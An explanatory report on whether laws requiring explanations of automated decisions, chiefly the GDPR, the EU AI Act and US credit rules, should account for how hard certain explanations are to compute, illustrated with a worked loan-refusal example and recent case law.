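# Should Legal Explanation Requirements Account for the Computational Cost of Explanation?

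## The question, the argument behind it and the terms it needs

When a lender uses an automated system to refuse someone a loan, the law in many places entitles the applicant to know why. The European Union's data protection law and its AI Act both contain provisions on explaining automated decisions, and United States credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for a refusal. An *explanation duty* is a legal obligation to tell a person, a user or an authority how or why an automated system reached a result. Computer scientists have proved that, for some kinds of model, certain precisely defined explanations are so hard to compute that no known method finds them quickly in every case. The question is whether lawmakers should consider this difficulty when deciding what explanations to require.

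### One refusal, several true answers

Suppose a lender's model takes five yes/no facts about an applicant: a missed payment, an unsteady job, high debt, a short credit history and a low income. Each fact is a *feature*. The model returns a refusal if the applicant has missed a payment, or if she has both an unsteady job and high debt. Credit history and income make no difference. One applicant has a missed payment, an unsteady job and high debt, but also a long credit history and an adequate income. The lender turns her down, and she asks why.

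The lender could give her a *sufficient reason*, a set of her own facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. "Missed payment" is one. "Unsteady job and high debt" is another. Padding either of them with irrelevant facts, such as her adequate income, yields more sufficient reasons, and in all 20 of the 32 possible subsets of her five facts qualify. Researchers therefore usually ask for a *subset-minimal* sufficient reason, from which no fact can drop out without losing the guarantee, and she has just the two. The *minimum* sufficient reason is the one with the fewest facts of all, in her case "missed payment". (The vocabulary varies. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation.)

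The lender could instead tell her what would have had to be different. A *counterfactual explanation* is a change to the input that would have changed the decision, usually the smallest such change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed the idea for decisions under EU data protection law and described the ideal as the closest possible world in which the result is different. For this applicant, the smallest change involves two facts. She must clear the missed payment and either find steady work or reduce her debt. Her two minimal sufficient reasons for refusal have no fact in common, so changing one fact leaves at least one of them in place, and that is enough to guarantee a refusal.

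Calling a change "smallest" also involves a choice. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines a counterfactual as the change that minimises a cost function, and someone has to decide what that function measures. The applicant's two options tie if it counts changed facts, but not if it measures difficulty and finding steady work is harder than reducing the debt.

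Now suppose the lender writes to her, "You missed a payment." That is true, and it is the shortest complete reason available. She settles the arrears and applies again with the same job and the same debt, and the lender refuses her again. She assumed that settling the arrears would be enough to get her accepted, but the lender had only given her a reason sufficient for refusal.

US credit law asks for the "principal reasons" for a refusal, which leaves room for a letter that says only "missed payment". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that a wider range of explanations than counterfactuals can meet this requirement. The letter would fall short of the stricter standard in Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), which says that a good explanation is truthful and also identifies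 the best point of intervention, meaning the change to the input that would have led to the result the person wanted.

A third style of answer is a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) lists scores based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, among the most prominent methods. In one simple version, the lender starts from an applicant with a clean file, adds the three bad facts one at a time in each of the six possible orders, and notes which fact changes the result to a refusal. The missed payment does so in four of the orders, the job in one and the debt in one. The scores are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, with zero for credit history and income. This ranking is sensible, but the applicant could not work out from the scores alone which changes would get her the loan.

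All of these are *local* explanations, which means each explains one decision. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. An example might be that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment and approves everyone who has neither a missed payment nor high debt.

Finally, the lender might explain a simpler stand-in instead of the model itself. A *proxy explanation* is one that comes from a stand-in or a heuristic, with no guarantee that it is true of the model. Its *fidelity* is the degree to which it agrees with what the model does. For example, the stand-in rule "refuse if there is a missed payment" gives the same result as the lender's model for 28 of the 32 possible applicants. It gives this applicant a true reason, but it also falsely implies that clearing the missed payment would get her the loan.

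### What "hard to compute" means

With five yes/no features, the lender can answer any of these questions by running the model on all 32 possible applicants. Each further feature doubles that number. At 50 features there are more than a quadrillion possible applicants, and at 100 more than 10^30. Trying them all is impractical, so the lender needs a faster method.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, usually draws the line at *polynomial time*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. (The cube of 100 is only a million.) The input here is the model together with the applicant's facts. The class P contains the yes/no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers, and the other classes that matter for explanations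 are easiest to see through the loan:

- *NP* contains the questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check, given the right evidence. "Could she win the loan by changing at most two facts?" is one. Anyone who names two changes that work has proved the point, and a single run of the model confirms it. Finding the changes may take far longer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare this to Sudoku, which is slow to solve and takes seconds to check.
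- *coNP* contains the questions whose "no" answers are quick to check. "Does a missed payment guarantee a refusal?" belongs here. One approved applicant with a missed payment would settle the matter against it. Confirming the guarantee means ruling out every such applicant, and for complicated models nobody knows a short way to do that.
- The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* stacks one of these searches on top of the other. "Is there a set of at most three facts that guarantees her refusal, whatever the rest are?" Even if someone hands over the right set, checking it is itself a coNP question. This is the question behind the minimum sufficient reason, which is why that explanation can be harder to find than a counterfactual.
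- *Counting problems* ask how many. "How many of the 32 possible applicants does the lender refuse?" (The answer is 20.) Counting is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any at all, and attribution scores that average over many hypothetical applicants run into problems of this type.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP translates quickly into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do.

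Hardness in this sense describes the *worst case*. It rules out an algorithm that is fast on every input, but it doesn't show whether any particular lender's model is hard to explain. The five-feature model above is trivial to explain even though it belongs to families of models that contain very hard cases. Fortnow notes that NP problems could be hard in this sense even if software works well on the ones people care about. In another post, Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he goes further and writes that we are running out of examples of real-world problems that are still out of reach for this reason.

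The hardness results also assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. The date matters because AI systems have lately been settling famous problems at a remarkable rate. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for it. He put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. If P = NP, hardness results of this kind would no longer rule out fast algorithms in theory, though the resulting algorithms might still be too slow to use.

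An earlier AI result calls for care with the common gloss of "NP-hard" as "takes exponential time". The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem about satisfying a logical formula, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but far from polynomial, and that it brings no improvement for many other problems in NP. The algorithm will not help a lender. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in the memory of any computer.

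### Obstacles that faster algorithms would not remove

Lenders also find explanations difficult for reasons that are easily confused with computational cost. As a rough test, a difficulty is computational if a much faster algorithm would remove it.

Accounting for computational cost would not help with explanations that are too long to understand. A lender can print every step of a neural network's calculation with little extra computation, but the applicant will learn nothing from it. Conversely, the minimum sufficient reason may be a single fact that takes an enormous search to find. The Cardiff post argues that an explanation can be true without including every step. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch, leaving out nearly all of the physics. This answers the argument that AI decisions cannot be explained because no human could follow all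 the steps, which is an argument about length. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* informally conjectures that if a model's decisions all have useful local explanations, the model must already be simple. If that is right, a complicated model would leave some applicants without a useful explanation however much computing power the lender had.

Trade secrecy is a separate issue. The lender has the explanation, or could get it, but does not want to disclose it because a competitor might copy the model or an applicant might game it. A court or regulator can weigh the lender's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation without knowing any complexity theory.

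Staff cost also includes paying people to write the letters, check them and answer the applicants who write back. Explanation duties can cost money less visibly too. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), which studies firms' rules for choosing which customers to target, finds that complying with a right to explanation can substantially affect profit. A firm that replaces a complicated rule with one it can state in a sentence may earn less, and faster explanation software would not recover that money unless it made the complicated rule acceptable.

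### The argument

The case for letting computational cost count can be put in four steps.

1. The law demands explanations of a certain kind for automated decisions.
2. For some models, explanations of that kind are infeasible to compute.
3. The law should not demand what is infeasible.
4. So the law should relax the duty, replace it with something else, or restrict the models that people may use.

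Relaxing the duty would mostly mean accepting proxy explanations. The most likely replacement is *behavioural testing*, in which an examiner judges a system by its outputs on chosen or sampled inputs, without explaining individual decisions. A restriction would apply to *model classes*, which are families of models of the same form, such as linear models, decision trees or neural networks. Artelt and colleagues come close to making the argument. They question whether it makes sense to ask for explanations that are NP-hard to compute and hard even to approximate, and suggest settling for reasonably good ones. They also say that the application determines whether it is acceptable to use models whose explanations are infeasible.

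Critics have challenged every premise. Premise 1 is weaker than it looks because the hardness results apply to exactly defined objects, and the statutes do not define any. The AI Act refers to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, which is a less exact standard than a minimum sufficient reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that scholars spent six years disputing whether EU data protection law created a right to an explanation at all. If "you missed a payment" satisfies the law, the lender may not need to compute anything hard.

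Assuming P ≠ NP, Premise 2 is a theorem for some pairings of model and explanation and false for others. Ordyniak and colleagues found that some explanations are prohibitively hard to compute even for models whose workings are fully open to inspection, such as decision trees and lists of if-then rules. The current dispute is over how much such results matter in practice. Artelt and colleagues concede that a hardness proof does not make a type of explanation useless, since heuristics often produce usable ones.

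The problem with premise 3 is the word "infeasible". An explanation may be infeasible for a given model, but the lender chose that model. Infeasibility is a weak excuse if a simpler model would have worked nearly as well, and a stronger one if the simpler model would have rejected many people who could have repaid.

The remedies in step 4 burden different people, so someone who accepts all three premises must still choose among them. Relaxing or replacing the duty lets the lender keep its model but gives the applicant less than the law first promised her. Restricting the model class preserves what she was promised but limits which models the lender can use. A more modest option is to require an explanation that is easier to compute. For example, a rule that accepted any subset-minimal sufficient reason would let the lender answer "unsteady job and high debt" without searching for the shortest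 sufficient reason.

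## What the GDPR and the EU AI Act require

The argument for considering how much computation an explanation takes assumes that the law requires a kind of explanation that can be infeasible to compute. EU law is a good test of this assumption because the EU's highest court has ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. The two relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The AI Act's duties take effect in stages.

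### The GDPR's text

Most GDPR duties fall on the *controller*, the party that decides how and why to process personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A controller can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

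Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR cover what a controller has to tell a person whose data it processes. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets them from someone else, and Article 15 when the person asks. For solely automated decisions, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

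The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in none of these articles. Under that recital, the safeguards around automated decisions should include a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals are part of the law's preamble, which guides courts in reading the law but creates no rights by itself. Scholars argued for years about what followed from this. Sceptics pointed out that lawmakers had left explanations out of Article 22's list of safeguards. They added that a controller who describes the logic when it collects the data can only describe the system in general, because it has not yet made a decision. Their opponents replied that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so information that omitted those reasons would not be "meaningful".

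### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold anything more.

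The agency lost in October 2019 but disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that the agency owed her at least four things: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her being refused a contract for €10 a month.

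The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which decided another case, *SCHUFA*, before ruling on it. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the Court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that it only supplied a score, and the phone operator in the Vienna case could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

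In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the EU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form they can understand. The judges compared the language versions of "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and decided that the information must be all of these.

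The judges also held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient answer, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's formula alone would therefore not have met the duty. The judges relied here on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU privacy law before the GDPR took effect. Under the guidelines, controllers should find simple ways to explain the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, but they do not have to disclose the full algorithm.

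A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Whether complexity is ever an excuse

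One passage in the judgment comes close to addressing computational cost. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the controller used in the automated decision-making, and "the complexity of the operations to be carried out" cannot relieve the controller of the duty to explain. A lender therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its model is complicated.

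The passage is about the complexity of making the decision. Finding an explanation is a separate computation, so the passage does not rule out every argument based on how much computation an explanation takes. A decision tree is quick to run, but Ordyniak and colleagues showed that some explanations of its decisions can be prohibitively hard to find. The Vienna court's questions did not raise this difficulty. A lender that gave no explanation because the search took too much computation would still have a weak case, since the Court treated the duty to explain as applying despite technical difficulty. But a lender that chooses a kind of explanation that takes less computation is still explaining, and the Court did not prescribe a single kind.

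The words "actually applied" limit that choice. "Equal weighting" is a simple rationale, but it did not explain the refusal. The Court said that if the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one CK received, the agency had to explain how it reached the actual result. An explanation that is easy to produce and read is therefore insufficient if it describes some other procedure.

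A lender might appeal to proportionality instead. Under recital 4 of the GDPR, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The Court applied this balancing to trade secrets and third parties' data. It is an open question whether a large computing bill could also count. Even if it did, recital 63 would not allow the lender to withhold all information from the person.

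### The smallest change or an informative one

The Court also said that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell her "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. It matters whether the Court meant the smallest such change, because finding it is NP-hard for some kinds of model.

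The wording does not require the smallest set of changes. The suggestion is also permissive, and a national court could accept other forms of explanation. The lender could tell the loan applicant with a missed payment, an unsteady job and high debt that fixing all three would have got her the loan, which takes one run of the model to confirm. The list is longer than she needs, but the lender can shorten it by undoing one change at a time. If it puts the high debt back, the model still approves her. If it then puts the unsteady job back as well, the model refuses her. So clearing the missed payment and finding steady work would have been enough. With 100 yes/no features, this takes at most about 5,000 runs. The lender cannot drop any single change from the final list, but a different list may be shorter.

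Some true answers would still be too little. The applicant learns almost nothing from "We would have accepted you if your file had looked like our best customer's." It also doesn't help her much to hear that no single change would have made a difference, which is what the lender would find if it varied her five facts one at a time. The Court said that the right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision and express their point of view, and that they need to understand the reasons first. An informative change without padding serves that purpose, and proof that no smaller change exists adds little to it.

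The same purpose makes the shortest sufficient reason look like a poor fit, since an applicant told only "missed payment" could win her challenge on that point and still be refused. Listing every subset-minimal sufficient reason is no solution either, because there can be too many. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least ten bad marks out of 20, and an applicant has all 20. Any ten of her marks guarantee the refusal, so she has 184,756 such reasons. Yet the lender could explain the "procedure and principles" in one sentence by saying that it refuses people with ten or more bad marks. Meeting the Court's standard can therefore take far less computation than the formal definitions suggest, at least for models with a rule short enough to state.

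### The GDPR's own limits on effort

The GDPR's limits on how much effort a controller has to make hardly affect this duty. Article 12(5) lets a controller charge a fee or refuse to act if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because someone keeps repeating it. The test concerns the request and the person making it, so an applicant who asks once why the lender refused her is not making an excessive request, even if the answer takes a great deal of computing.

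Article 14(5)(b) comes closer, because it excuses a controller from notifying people about data it got from elsewhere if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That notice would include the logic of automated decisions, so a credit agency might invoke the exception to avoid writing unprompted to millions of people. But the exception applies only to Article 14, and Article 15 has no counterpart, so a controller cannot use it to refuse someone who asks for the information, as CK did.

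Under Article 12(3) of the GDPR, a controller normally has a month to answer a request, and can take up to two more months where the complexity and number of requests make that necessary. A lender whose explanation needed weeks of computing could plausibly use this extension, but it would still have to produce the explanation.

EU lawmakers sometimes write exceptions for technical difficulty. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft of amendments to the GDPR, contains one for sensitive data that end up in an AI model by accident. A controller would normally have to erase the data. If that were impossible or took "manifestly disproportionate effort", for instance because the controller would have to re-engineer the model, it could instead stop the data from influencing outputs or reaching other people. The draft's recitals on access requests and automated decisions offer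 no such alternative when an explanation is hard to compute.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, the Commission's version would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

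The Council, which represents the member states' governments, resisted the first of these changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. The May draft still describes the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it keeps the looser test for contracts.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main GDPR points as the definition of personal data, the use of sensitive data and the training of AI. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects in February.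 Article 22 of the GDPR remains unchanged for now.

The proposed changes to Article 22 concern when a controller may automate a decision and don't lower the standard for explaining one. If the looser contract test became law, controllers could automate more decisions, and more people would probably be entitled to explanations.

### The AI Act's duties

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. If a loan officer considers the model's score along with other evidence and then decides, the applicant may have no claim to one. *SCHUFA* extends the right to some of these applicants, but not all, because the score itself counts as the decision only if the officer relies on it heavily enough.

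The AI Act covers some of the remaining cases. It separates the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. Annex I concerns products that EU safety law already regulates, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), so the lender's model would normally qualify.

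Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". That qualification suggests that a provider may lawfully sell some high-risk systems without this ability. Article 26(11) requires a deployer to tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, but does not require it to give reasons for those decisions.

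Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

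Article 86 does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can also restrict the duty. Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would rely on the GDPR, while an applicant whose loan officer made a real decision of his own would rely on Article 86.

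Such an applicant might learn from a letter that the model gave her a high risk score, that the officer checked her payslips and found nothing to outweigh the score, and that her missed payment and her debt counted most. That letter could meet the standard without anyone searching for a minimum sufficient reason.

### When Article 86 takes effect

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The regulation amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, so that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Those sections include Articles 13 and 26(11). The regulation did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and therefore keeps the general date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation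 Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on that date. An anonymous guide for deployers, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, gives the same date for Article 86 specifically, though the regulation's text is much better evidence.

Article 86 formally applies but may have little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the rules that lawmakers postponed. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, but an applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

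Even if she won that point, she would face Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the date the Chapter III rules apply, the Act binds operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every private lender's current system from Article 86 as well. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes an even broader exemption, under which further units of a type and model can follow without additional obligations if one unit was lawfully on the market in time and the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities have no such open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 111(2) makes no exception for duties that can be met without a redesign, though one could argue that lawmakers meant only to spare operators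 from redesigning old systems, and that answering a request for an explanation requires no redesign.

Until December 2027, the AI Act also does not oblige the lender to reveal that it used a high-risk system, or the provider to supply the information that an explanation would draw on. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its timeline, several member states had still not appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. Article 86 probably gives a refused applicant little she could enforce before the end of 2027, and it may give her nothing for as long as the lender keeps using its old system unchanged.

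### What the texts leave unspecified

Neither law requires a minimal explanation. The GDPR requires a concise one, but a letter that names four factors is concise even if three would have guaranteed the refusal. Neither law sets a level of fidelity, so a judge deciding whether a stand-in rule was close enough to the lender's model would find no required percentage or method of measurement in them. Neither sets a computing budget either. The of closest provision is the GDPR's deadline of one month, extendable to three, and Article 86 of the AI Act has no deadline.

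Premise 1, in the form the argument needs, is therefore false for EU law. The law can require a lender to give a true and readable explanation without requiring a minimum sufficient reason or the smallest counterfactual.

But checking that an explanation is true can also take a lot of computation. For a complicated model, it can be hard to confirm a general statement, such as that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment. Confirming that a particular change would have got this applicant the loan takes one run of the model. A lender that wants to give true explanations with little computation therefore has good reason to follow the Court's suggestion and tell people which changes would have altered the result.

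## What credit rules and medical rules require

EU data protection law and the AI Act mostly do not specify what form an explanation must take. Rules for a single sector are often more specific, so they could still support the argument's first premise, that the law requires a kind of explanation that can be infeasible to compute. US credit law is the most likely to support it, because its official commentary even describes how a lender can pick its reasons. Medical rules are a useful contrast because the explanation usually goes to a clinician.

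### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars US lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Amendments in 1976 added a duty to give reasons. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an *adverse action notice*, which either states the specific reasons or explains how to get them. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the notice.

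Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires the notice to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low.

The CFPB's official commentary on this part of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires no specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender cannot leave out any principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But it does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address too briefly.

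### Picking reasons from a score

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each fact about an applicant. The lender approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons for a denial from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

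The lender that refused the applicant with a missed payment, an unsteady job and high debt could have written its model as a scorecard. A clean payment record would earn two points, a steady job one point and low debt one point. Credit history and income would earn nothing, and an applicant would need at least three points to pass. This scorecard gives the same answer as the original rule for all 32 possible applicants.

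She scores zero. Suppose half of the applicants who scored exactly three lost a point for their job and the other half lost one for their debt. On average, they have two points for payments and half a point each for job and debt. She falls two points short of that average on payments and half a point short on each of the others, so the missed payment comes first.

Comparing her with all applicants can produce a different order. If nine in ten applicants had missed a payment and nine in ten had steady jobs, the averages would be 0.2 points for payments and 0.9 for jobs, and her job would rank above her missed payment. The CFPB accepts both methods, so Regulation B does not define one mathematically correct list of reasons.

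Both methods also require little computation. Once the lender has the averages, it does one subtraction per factor and sorts the results, so a scorecard with 100 factors is hardly more work than one with five. The lender never has to search through combinations of facts, as it might to find a minimum sufficient reason.

A neural network does not award separate points for each fact, so the lender has no shortfalls to compare, and it is unclear what would count as a "substantially similar" result. Lenders can use feature attributions instead, but the commentary does not prescribe a particular attribution method.

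### A notice for the refused applicant

Regulation B comes with sample forms. Its Appendix C, in the copy on CustomsMobile, confirms that a lender who uses form C-1 properly satisfies the duty to give notice. The form contains a checklist of reasons, and the lender could tick three of them for this applicant:

- Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
- Temporary or irregular employment
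- Excessive obligations in relation to income

This is accurate, specific and short, but she still can't tell from it which changes would get her the loan.

Whether the lender could tick only the missed payment depends on how its system reached the decision. If the system checks payment records first and automatically refuses anyone who has missed a payment, the commentary requires the lender to name the missed payment. The lender could not truthfully add her job or her debt, because the system never used them. If the system adds up the scorecard instead, her job and her debt also lower her score, and the lender must list them too if they were principal reasons.

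These two systems accept and refuse the same people. A sufficient reason depends only on which applicants a model accepts and refuses, so the applicant has the same sufficient reasons under both systems. The lawful notices may differ, however, so the lender could compute her minimum sufficient reason without knowing which notice to send.

A notice can probably be lawful without containing a sufficient reason. If an applicant has all 20 bad marks, the lender that refuses anyone with ten or more could list the four on which she fell furthest short of the average. Those four alone do not guarantee a refusal, and if she fixed them, the lender would still refuse her for the other 16.

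Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that uses a credit bureau's score in refusing an applicant must separately disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant's credit. The lender must list these factors in order of their effect on the score.

The key factors explain the bureau's score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision. A bureau with no information about the applicant's job could not list her job as a factor, even if the lender gave it great weight. A lender therefore cannot meet its duty under Regulation B by passing on the key factors. It also cannot simply tell her that it consulted a credit report. If the lender refused her because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice has to mention those debts.

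### Models too complex to explain

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB accepted that identifying the reasons could be difficult or even impossible for some models, which is close to the argument's second premise. But it drew the opposite conclusion, that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying they did not understand their own models.

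Some lenders rely on post-hoc methods, which analyse a finished model to estimate what drove its decisions. The CFPB also warned in a footnote that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these estimates, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

The circular drew on court rulings and a Senate report to explain the purposes of the notice. Lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they will have to explain themselves. Applicants who know the reasons for a decision can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake in the lender's information. A counterfactual explanation would often help an applicant improve her credit more than a list of factors would, but the CFPB did not ask lenders for one.

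The CFPB applied the same approach to the sample forms in 2023. Under its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), a lender that uses AI cannot tick the nearest reason on the checklist if its actual reason is not listed. If the lender cut a customer's credit limit because of what she bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

Lawyers criticized the 2022 circular in JD Supra's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* for giving no guidance on how to comply, even though the CFPB had acknowledged in a July 2020 blog post that AI made compliance challenging. The CFPB has since added a warning to its post *Innovation spotlight* that the post gives "an incomplete description" of the requirements.

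The complaint has some merit. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported on examinations of lenders that use credit scoring models. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, examiners found that car lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

To check the principal reasons it gives, a lender first has to decide what counts as a principal reason in its model. This is easy for a scorecard but much less clear for a neural network. If the lender adopts an exact definition from the research literature, such as one based on Shapley values, it might find the scores very hard to compute. But Regulation B does not require that definition, so the lender would have chosen to take on the hard computation.

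### What remains of the circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it said it would now issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement and that firms' reliance on the old guidance was no reason to keep it. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", because the CFPB was still reviewing the documents.

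The National Consumer Law Center, which advises lawyers who represent consumers, argues that the withdrawal changes little in law because the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in place (NCLC, 2025). It also notes that the CFPB did not criticise the reasoning of any particular document. The circulars were never binding, and the requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors actually used comes from the commentary, which has no exception for complicated models. A lender could now argue more easily that nothing prohibits it from using a model it cannot explain, but it would still have to give each refused applicant accurate reasons, which it could not do with such a model.

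The withdrawal probably matters more in practice. The CFPB said in the notice that it would not prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other regulators can still enforce the law, and applicants can sue.

No confirmed guidance has replaced the circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns adverse action notices. The most important change removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group.

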